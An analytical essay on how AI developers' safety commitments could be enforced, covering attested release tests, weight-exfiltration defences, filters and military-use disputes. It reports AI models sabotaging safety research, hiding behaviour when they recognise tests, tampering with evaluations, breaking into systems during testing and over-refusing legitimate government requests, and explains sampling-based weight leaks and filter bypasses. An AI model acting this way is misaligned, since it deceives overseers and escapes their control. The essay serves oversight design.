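An automatic trigger might also have gone off too early. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold but posed little risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite a threshold when they have technically crossed it but the result looks harmless. The freedom to rewrite thresholds weakens a pledge, but a company that gave up that freedom might have to forfeit a bond or halt a project over a model that everyone considered safe.

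A developer could instead pledge to limit the resources that determine the pace. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. If the developer in the earlier example had to fit its training into the remaining 5%, it would have 5,000 chips, and its 29-day run would take about 19 months.

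Chips can't measure how much compute goes to each purpose without a way to distinguish the purposes, so the proposal relies on auditors with extensive internal access. Safety research is easier to audit because the company must publish the results. The company therefore has little reason to disguise commercial research as safety work, and auditors only have to check that the results are public.

### Could a waiting period be a time lock?

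In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project has a stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may take part in AI research. The nine-month wait would give people outside the company time to use a model before it starts improving its successors, and would delay when a model could sabotage AI research.

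A time lock like the one on a bank vault looks ideal for enforcing a date. The chip would need a reliable source of time, since its owner could otherwise set its clock forward. It could get the time from an outside server that signs each answer together with a fresh random number.

Deciding when the wait begins is harder. Developers keep adjusting a model after its first complete version, and every adjustment changes the weights and their hash. If each change restarted the clock, fixing a small fault would mean waiting another 90 days. Otherwise, the developer could register a half-trained model on the first day, keep training it, and deploy the finished model on day 90. Amodei's version would also need a measure of "much stronger", and ability is difficult to measure.

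The lock would then have to distinguish AI research from other work, but a model does the same kind of computation whether it is writing software for a customer or for training its successor. The chips in a company's research cluster could block any weights less than 90 days old, but its engineers could open the public version of the model on their laptops and copy the code it writes to the cluster. The AI Futures Project would leave it to auditors to decide which activity counts as AI research.

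A cruder lock that stopped everyone except outside testers from running the new model for 90 days would be easier to enforce, because a machine could check it without information about what the model was being used for. Guarantee processors would encrypt the weights when training ended and decrypt them only on the testers' machines until the 90 days had passed. This would not solve the problem of the starting date.

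A 90-day wait would cost the developer three months of revenue from its best model and delay benefits to customers, such as repairs to insecure software. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would hold back as much progress as a six-month wait once did. A company that bound itself alone could fall far behind in that time, so the wait is easier to accept as a law for every developer, as Amodei proposes, than as one company's pledge.

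## Tests that must be passed before release

A waiting period delays every new model, however safe it is. A release gate would let a developer finish a model but not release it to the public until it passed an agreed test. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models before release, but each company decides which tests count and who may run them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though the institute had worked with the company before.

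### How a release key would work

Suppose a developer pledges not to release any model that solves more than 20 of 200 hacking tasks. A gate could enforce this as follows:

1. The developer and an outside tester agree on the limit, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets. The tester publishes a hash commitment to the tasks and to the program that runs and marks them.
2. When training ends, guarantee processors encrypt the weights and divide the key among several holders. The developer publishes the hash of the weights.
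3. The holders release the key to a single attested test machine. It loads the weights and the tasks and checks both hashes.
4. The machine runs the test and signs a statement containing the two hashes, the score and the date. The statement goes into a public log.
5. If the score is 20 or lower, the holders release the key to servers whose attestations show approved software.
6. Each server decrypts the weights in protected memory and refuses to start if their hash differs from the one in the statement.

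The holders only have to check a signature and compare two numbers, so software could do their job.

Most of these parts exist. Hashes and public logs are routine, and cloud companies sell services that release a key only to a machine with the right attestation. Asad and Grunseid describe a similar mechanism inside Nvidia's chips, which in protected mode release their session keys only after their attestation is verified.

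The second step is not yet possible. On today's chips, a developer trains a model in memory the developer can read, and so has a usable copy of the weights before anyone can lock them. The developer could ignore the key holders and put that copy on ordinary servers. Guarantee processors would prevent this, but nobody has built one.

Customers could provide a weaker control point in the meantime. A bank's software could send data only to servers with an attested passing score, much as iPhones check Apple's servers. The developer couldn't remove that check on its own. But it could still sell the untested model to everyone else, so the strength of this control would depend on the combined buying power of the customers who required the score.

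The parties would also have to decide what happens if the tester never runs the test. If the holders release the key anyway after 30 days, the developer can release an untested model when the tester is slow. If they don't, the tester can block a release by doing nothing. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so an updated model would need a new test. This stops a developer from testing one model and releasing another, but it would also delay urgent repairs.

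### Attested tests

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of the testing and serving steps in 2025. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a downloadable model from Meta, in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's servers and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: a multiple-choice exam, a summarization test and a check for toxic replies. The environment signed a statement tying the result to the hashes of the model and the test. A second environment then served the model to users, and it aborted if the weights didn't match the audited ones.

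The prototype was slow because its environment had no AI chip. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 rather than $0.12. That is about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction says 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the figure for an ordinary processor with no protected environment.)

Memory was also limited, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the exam and the original 58.9%. Their design lets a provider test the compressed copy and then serve the original, which could be a problem for a release gate. The compressed copy gave toxic replies 2.4% of the time and the original 2.6%, so with a limit of 2.5% the copy would pass and the original would fail. Chance can also affect the result, as the same compressed model scored 2.0% on one ordinary server and 1.7%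 on another. A gate should therefore test the exact version the developer will release, and test it more than once if the score is near the limit.

Newer hardware has removed most of the overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that it stayed at about 3% even when a model with 229 billion weights ran across eight B200 chips. In April 2026, Ansari rated attested safety evaluations as requiring R&D, mainly because protected mode didn't yet work across several chips. It now works across several chips within one machine, but Asad and Grunseid didn't measure runs across several machines, which the largest models need.

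A test also needs far fewer machines than a training run, so an outside institute could keep them in its own building, where the developer couldn't tamper with the chips. The developer would then worry that the institute might tamper with the chips to steal the weights. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks today's protected hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China. For the most sensitive cases, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

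### Keeping both sides' secrets

The tester also has reasons to keep the test secret. Harack points out that a developer who knows the questions can "teach to the test", and that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information.

The first trial of a mutually secret test took place in 2024. Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, used the small, old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public, in place of their real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it.

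In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, released in 2025. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with private prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve of AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

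*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One side rents a protected machine, but renting it gives that side no special power except to switch it off. Both sides check the machine's attestation, upload their secrets and review each other's code. Either side may black out parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The test runs once both sides approve.

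Google's model didn't fully fit this scheme. Rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. The trial also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. That may be acceptable when both sides want an honest result, but if the test is meant to stop Google from releasing a model, another company would have to sign the report.

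AVERI's own staff also graded the model's replies. A release gate would need either a program that grades as well as they do or a signed verdict from AVERI. With a signed verdict, AVERI would be the oracle.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said that methods like this still needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they could suit leading models. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. This bottleneck would matter a great deal for a release test that every update must pass, although the parties could reuse most of the paperwork.

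### Tests with zero-knowledge proofs

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes attested test results as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs that takes less computation. But the proofs don't depend on a chipmaker, and *zkLLMPoT* uses them in an order that would suit a release gate. The auditor first fixes what to measure and the range of acceptable values. The developer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to it. Finally, the developer proves that the committed model's score is in the range.

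For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, committing takes 138–206 seconds, proving takes 41–59 seconds and the auditor's check takes less than half a second. Committing takes roughly 130 seconds per billion weights, so it would take about a day and a half for a model with a trillion weights on the single chip that the researchers used. The developer would do this once per version. These times are sums of separate measurements on made-up numbers, and no real model has gone through a complete audit.

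Two limits of the method matter more for a release test than its speed. First, it measures the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which could show how likely the model is to refuse a request but not whether it can break into a network over several hours. Second, the auditor has to send the test text to the developer, so each set of questions can be used only once. With a protected machine, the questions can stay secret and be reused.

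### Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed a lighter scheme that wouldn't need a release key. Tang complains in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders can't tell whether the system they are using is the one the company tested, or whether the published transcripts are complete. The model called "Model 4.5" may change from one day to the next.

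Tang's remedy has three steps. First, each version of a model has a hash in its name and always gives the same output for the same input, so others can replay a test. Second, the company runs its safety tests in a trusted execution environment that permanently records the full transcripts. Third, the company puts an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits to a condition for revealing it, such as public models being ahead of it on every risk the company tracks. Once the model is revealed, anyone can check the hash and repeat the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that particular outputs came from the committed model.

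The scheme would make a dishonest safety report risky, because the evidence would eventually come out. It would not stop a dangerous release, since a company could publish an honest record of a bad score and release the model anyway. The check could also come years late, because the models people worry about most are those that stay ahead of public ones the longest. Still, Tang's first two steps need no new hardware, and a developer that adopted them would already have built much of what a release gate requires.

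### What a passing score establishes

A gate can confirm that a particular test ran on a particular set of weights and gave a particular score, but people have to judge whether that score means the model is safe.

Even a perfect score does not rule out rare failures. If a model gives no harmful replies to 500 test prompts, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 per million requests. This estimate applies only to requests like those in the test.

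A low score on an ability test may also mean that the tester didn't push the model hard enough. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. A test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The gate can require a set number of attempts, but someone has to guess how many an attacker could make. Better tools might also appear after release and make the same weights more capable, and the weights' hash would still match the one recorded with the passing score.

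Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, AISI found in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview sabotaged the research in 7% of cases where it had to continue from an earlier point, compared with 0–4% for the other models. In most of those cases, the model's written reasoning didn't match what it did. AISI cautioned that the real rates might be higher, because Claude models had become good at telling when they were being tested. It also measured whether a model could recognise material it hadn't written, since this could reveal a test that starts in the middle of an invented task.

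If a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the test will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. A gate with a 1% limit would then open. Attestation would not detect the problem, because every signature and hash would be correct.

A protected machine might allow better tests, though. Trask and colleagues mention that activation probing, in which testers read a model's internal signals, normally requires the weights. Inside the machine, testers could do this without taking a copy, and they might look for signs that the model has recognised the test. But somebody would have to interpret the signals, and interpretation is harder to turn into a rule than counting solved tasks.

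AI agents have also tampered with evaluations, as *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) describes. Trask and colleagues speculate that a protected machine would halt if a model altered the test program, because the program's hash would no longer match. That would work only if the machine kept hashing its software during the test, since the hashes recorded at startup wouldn't change.

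### Tests as targets

Once a company's permission to sell its product depends on a test score, the company has a reason to train for the test. Some training on test questions happens by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

Companies can also retake a test until they pass. In another case that Trask and colleagues cite, a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best one. If each of 27 versions had an independent 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 94%. A gate should therefore log every attempt and become stricter, or charge more, with each one.

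Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. They have to trust the tester, who might make the test too easy for a company that pays for it or too hard for one the tester dislikes. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar questions.

The tester could reduce the need for trust by committing to a large pool of tasks before the developer finishes the model, drawing some at random for each test, and publishing those afterwards so that others can judge their quality. A pool of 10,000 tasks would supply 50 tests of 200 tasks each, which would last less than a year if the developer updated the model every week and each update had to be tested. Someone would then have to write new tasks and decide whether solving 20 of them was as alarming as solving 20 of the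 old ones.

With the gate, people thus have to trust the tester instead of the developer. That may be an improvement if the tester doesn't profit from the release, but the pledge still depends on the tester being reliable.

### Use inside the company

A release gate does not cover models that a company uses only internally, or models that do damage during testing, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did. A company may use a new model for its own research for months before offering it to customers, or never offer it at all. A strict gate could encourage such internal use, since a model that fails the release test may still be very useful inside the company.

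The key holders could apply the same method earlier by releasing the weights first to a sealed test machine, then to the company's internal servers after the model passes one test, and to public servers after it passes another. But during reinforcement learning, a model may write programs and run commands long before there are finished weights to test.

Testing intermediate versions would narrow this gap. Suppose the developer tests a new version every 24 hours and each test takes three hours. If training stops during the test, the run loses an eighth of its time. If training continues, the model may act for three more hours before anyone learns that it has failed. Either way, almost a day of training can pass between tests. During that time, the company has to rely on its sandboxes and monitoring, because the last passing score applies to an earlier version of the model.

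## Keeping model weights from being stolen or moved

Guarding model weights should be easier to automate than testing a model, because it only requires checking which computers may hold a particular file, not judging whether the model is dangerous. The file is also very large, and it can leave a data centre only over a network link, on a physical device or hidden in the model's replies.

RAND (2024) concentrated on weights partly because few people need to read them. Software can let staff use a model without letting them copy its weights. A model's architecture is harder to protect because many researchers need to know it, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company's research ideas have no single file to guard. Someone can also give them away in a short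 conversation.

But RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and warns that a good defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Companies' existing pledges cover this kind of theft. A stricter pledge would also stop a company from moving its own weights, for example by publishing them or sending them to a badly protected data centre. Most of the controls below do little to prevent this.

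### Limits on outgoing data

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If a thief can send out 10 megabytes per second, copying the model takes

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 200,000 seconds,

or 2.3 days. At 100 kilobytes per second it takes about 231 days. The security team then has months to notice, and the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

The limit has to apply to the data centre as a whole. If each of 10,000 servers could send 100 kilobytes per second, together they could leak the model in 33 minutes. A thief could also cut the 231 days to 58 by first compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which would make the stolen model only somewhat worse.

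Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits of this kind among more than 100 new security controls. The company considered these limits more experimental than the other controls, many of which were standard practice elsewhere. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

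A low limit on outbound data conflicts with selling the model, though. If a token is about four bytes of text, 100 kilobytes per second is enough for 25,000 tokens per second, or 50 tokens per second for each of 500 customers. A leading developer has far more customers than that, so it has to set a much higher limit, and a thief can try to send the weights out within that limit.

### Checking where the replies come from

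A language model usually picks each token at random from several plausible ones. A thief who controlled the server could instead pick "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, while an accomplice posing as a customer collected the bits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defence against this. It relies on the fact that the "random" choices come from a seed, a starting number that determines all of them:

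1. A separate gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed.
2. A second server, which the thief doesn't control, chooses some of the logged replies at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them with the same seeds.
3. It compares each token with the one that the seed should have produced.
4. If there are too many differences, the security team investigates.

The second server can check all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel, which typically uses the hardware at least three times more efficiently than generating them one by one. But in the researchers' experiments, rounding differences between runs left about 2% of tokens uncertain even when the seed was known, and a thief could still hide data in those tokens.

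For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic. If a developer sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days rather than about one. The calculation assumes that the thief can't touch the hardware, can't send signals in other ways, such as by timing replies, and hasn't compromised the logs or the second server.

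The 2025 method also leaves open when to raise the alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested raising it at the first token that method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly all harmless traffic and missed the simpler of two attacks entirely. The paper's own method adds up weaker evidence over many replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the normal traffic doesn't change. It caught the simpler attack in every trial, typically within 14 replies, but missed some slower leaks by a better-informed thief.

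Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can reduce leaks through this route but never rule them out, because a server has to send replies. A very slow leak may be no use for stealing a whole model, but it could carry a small secret such as an encryption key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. A developer that relies on encryption therefore has to keep the keys away from the servers' ordinary software.

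### Encryption and approval by two people

Limits on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive. Encryption tied to particular chips would make the drive useless. The developer encrypts the weights, then encrypts the decryption key separately with each approved chip's public key. Only those chips can recover the key, and they decrypt the weights only in protected memory. The weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secrets, as TEE.fail demonstrated on server processors.

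Some employees still need access to the weights for their work. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require a second person to approve this access. By May 2025, it had introduced that requirement, and employees also had to give a reason for each request.

Requiring a second person helps less when more people are eligible to fill either role. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each eligible employee's account, independently of the others, and needs any two of them. With ten eligible employees, the attacker has an 18% chance of getting at least one account but only a 1.6% chance of getting at least two. With 50 employees, those chances rise to 64% and 26%. RAND accordingly treats reducing the number of people with access as a critical part of defending against insiders.

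Anthropic no longer promises in its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval applies mainly to these insiders and still makes theft harder for them.

### Isolated networks

A developer could go further and keep its weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. This would suit storage and some research better than a product that serves customers online.

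Anthropic has tried parts of this idea. In April 2026 it began two "moonshot" security projects, one on a highly secure research environment and the other on proving which model produced an output. In May it postponed the deadline for the projects' first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" in the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

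On 19 October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the goals of both projects. For the first, it had built prototype air-gapped environments, mostly to learn how much they would slow its staff, but had not given them comparable physical security. It planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems.

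The second project produced a prototype that checks, on live traffic, whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic now calls this "inference verification" rather than "provable inference", because it thinks a formal proof is only one of several ways to get enough assurance. While building the prototype, the company started signing all its internal token traffic so that any later change to the tokens could be detected. The signatures have detected one very rare and harmless fault. They would not detect a compromised server that altered its tokens before signing them, so the company still needs to check what the server computed.

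### Security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should usually defeat. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys |
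| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, isolated storage, trusted execution environments where available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Measures that were not yet possible in 2024 |

Rinberg and colleagues designed their check mainly to help developers move from SL3 to SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be needed for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic declared in November that it had met that threshold. The policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic does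 not promise to meet it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, had also covered security. Anthropic argued at the time that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, citing RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

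That doesn't explain why SL4 should also be optional. Anthropic's argument about competitors applies more directly. Anthropic reasons that if one company paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A thief could also steal a similar model from one of them. The argument is reasonable, but it means the commitment gives way under the competitive pressure that a binding pledge is supposed to withstand.

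A promise to reach SL4 would be hard to enforce automatically because a machine can't check whether a company would "likely thwart" most operations by a foreign intelligence agency. It can check narrower requirements, such as that a network link carries no more than 100 kilobytes per second. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Who counts as an insider?

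Anthropic's ASL-3 standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that the company was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that if an executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, staff there could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

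Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections apply in all the cloud environments the company uses. He later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought "insider" could include people at partner companies, and pointed to a US government definition of insider risk. Habryka objected that this might exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100.

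Karnofsky then explained that the exemption was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, and said Anthropic seemed well protected against partners' staff who had access only to the machines. The exemption he described is narrower than the one in the policy, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights".

The two sides also disagree about how well the cloud companies' machines would protect the weights. Amazon designed its servers so that its own staff cannot log in to a customer's machine, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. Habryka doubts that today's data centres could withstand a competent team with unlimited time at the hardware. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic won't discuss the arrangements it has with particular partners.

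If model weights were encrypted so that only approved chips could decrypt them, the exact wording of a company's security commitment would matter less, because the restriction would apply regardless of who employs the person with access to the chip. The company would still have to say whether it promises to withstand an attack on the chip.

### Binding the owner as well

Anthropic can raise its own limit on outgoing data, have two executives approve a transfer, or add chips to its approved list, though it recommends that the industry eventually restrict what insiders can do with the most capable models, "up to and including the company's CEO". Such restrictions would stop a rogue chief executive, but the company as a whole could still vote to remove the restrictions.

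To bind the company too, someone else has to share control of the list. One proposal is a closed group of chips, each with the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues describe. It could work like this:

1. Each guarantee processor has a secret key that never leaves it. The developer and an outside body both sign a list of the matching public keys, and the chips on that list form the group.
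2. The developer trains the model inside the group. Whenever weights leave a chip, its guarantee processor encrypts them so that only other members can read them.
3. Replies to customers leave the group as text, at a limited rate.
4. Nobody can add a chip to the list without both signatures.

If the company then decided to publish the file, the public would get only encrypted data. That would block the breach in advance.

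As with chip licences, the outside body would gain power over the developer. If 5% of 100,000 chips failed each year, the developer would need to add about 5,000 replacements a year, and its computing power would slowly shrink if the outside body stopped signing. The developer would also lose the model if it lost the whole group of chips, unless it had divided a backup key among outside holders. The scheme could protect only models trained entirely inside the group, since the developer might have readable copies of any other model.

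A thief wants a model's weights because training a similar model costs too much. The developer has the code, data and money, so it could train a near-copy on ordinary chips or train a new model on the old one's outputs. It could then use the new weights however it liked without moving the protected ones. To prevent this, the commitment would also have to cover the developer's other training runs, but a closed group of chips can't monitor what happens on chips outside it.

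Until guarantee processors exist, a cloud company could partly restrain a developer that rents its machines. Because the company controls the network links, it could refuse any bulk data transfer that an agreed outsider hadn't approved. But this would rely on the same cloud staff who steal the weights in Habryka's scenario.

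## Restrictions on how models are used

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse some requests, because every request passes through its machines. It loses this ability when it installs the model on a customer's machines, and once the weights are public, nobody can screen every request.

| Setting | Where a forbidden use could be stopped | Who can remove the control |
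|---|---|---|
| Served by the developer | Filters and customer accounts on the developer's servers | The developer |
| Installed on a customer's or government's machines | Behaviour trained into the weights; any filters the customer runs | The customer, by switching off filters, retraining the model or replacing it |
| Public weights | Only what training put into the weights or kept out of them | Anyone with the skill and chips to retrain the model |

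*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling models in use. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not too skilled. Ansari rates none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters on subjects where it thought the model could help people do serious harm. They work as follows:

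1. A user sends a request to Anthropic's servers.
2. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems separate from the main model, check the conversation for hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation.
3. If no classifier triggers, Fable 5 answers.
4. If one does, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.
5. Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

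Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless, which makes them less likely to miss a harmful one. They still triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists were affected more, because at first most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

### How often filters fail

The evidence doesn't give a single failure rate. One outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known techniques for getting past filters, and the model complied with none of the requests. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

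Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 because it had learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's filters. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and it considered the task routine defensive work. A failure rate for the filters would depend on whether bypasses like this one count as failures.

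Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, but it also thinks it's probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

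Finding weaknesses is getting faster too. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated system for finding jailbreaks with the bug bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across 24 pairings of eight bounty questions with three generations of classifier, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

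This suggests that months of human testing can miss weaknesses that an automated search finds in two days. It also isn't a failure rate, because Anthropic didn't publish how often either method got a fully harmful answer. Anthropic can use the system to repair its filters first. A well-funded attacker could build a similar system, but would have to avoid getting its accounts banned.

### Who can switch the filter off

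These filters restrict Anthropic's customers but not Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted for chosen partners, such as companies that defend critical software. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a looser biology filter, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Both decisions may have been sensible, but no technical mechanism required anyone else's consent.

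Customers may not know which restrictions apply to them. Anthropic said that further safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). These safeguards would have made the model less effective in about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic backed down after an outcry, according to the blogger drkpxl in *Claude Fable 5*.

Attestation would let outsiders such as regulators check that a filter was on. The server's chip would sign a statement of which model and which filtering classifier had handled a request. Anthropic could publish only a hash of the classifier, so that attackers couldn't test attacks on a copy. If Anthropic removed the filter, outsiders could prove it afterwards.

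To prevent a company from removing its filter, outside key holders would have to release the weights only to servers running an approved filter, as in the release gate described earlier. Requiring their approval for every change would cause the same delays as that gate, and in August it could have left biologists with an overcautious filter for longer. The key holders could let the company make its filter stricter without approval, but they would need a way to tell which of two classifiers is stricter. This can be unclear, because a new classifier may block more of some requests and fewer of others.

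No major provider offers attested filters yet. Ansari found that Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, OpenAI and Anthropic all run or sell filters, but none issues a certificate that ties an output to its input, the model's weights and the protected environment that produced it. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so that they can recognise those parts when a customer's program sends them back, but outsiders can't use the signatures to check which filter ran.

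Ansari's rating for such certificates implies that they are roughly five to ten years away. That may be too pessimistic, since within weeks of Ansari's paper Anthropic had a prototype that checked live outputs against a specific set of weights.

### Military use

The military disputes of 2026 show what happens when the customer runs the model or has more power than the developer. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

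Those terms were "a purely contractual limit", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores.

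In late 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department later labeled the company a supply chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a label issued under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive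 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought in November that the court would probably agree.

Claude had restrictions built into the model as well as those in contract terms. The appeals court noted that the built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users asked for. The district court described a 2025 incident in which the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

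A refusal trained into the weights still works on a classified network that the developer can't reach, and the developer can remove it there only by supplying a new model. But trained refusals are poorly suited to blocking the two forbidden uses. A model that picks out vehicles in an aerial photograph can't determine whether a person will check the result before anyone fires. The department also tests each version before approving it and can reject one that refuses too much.

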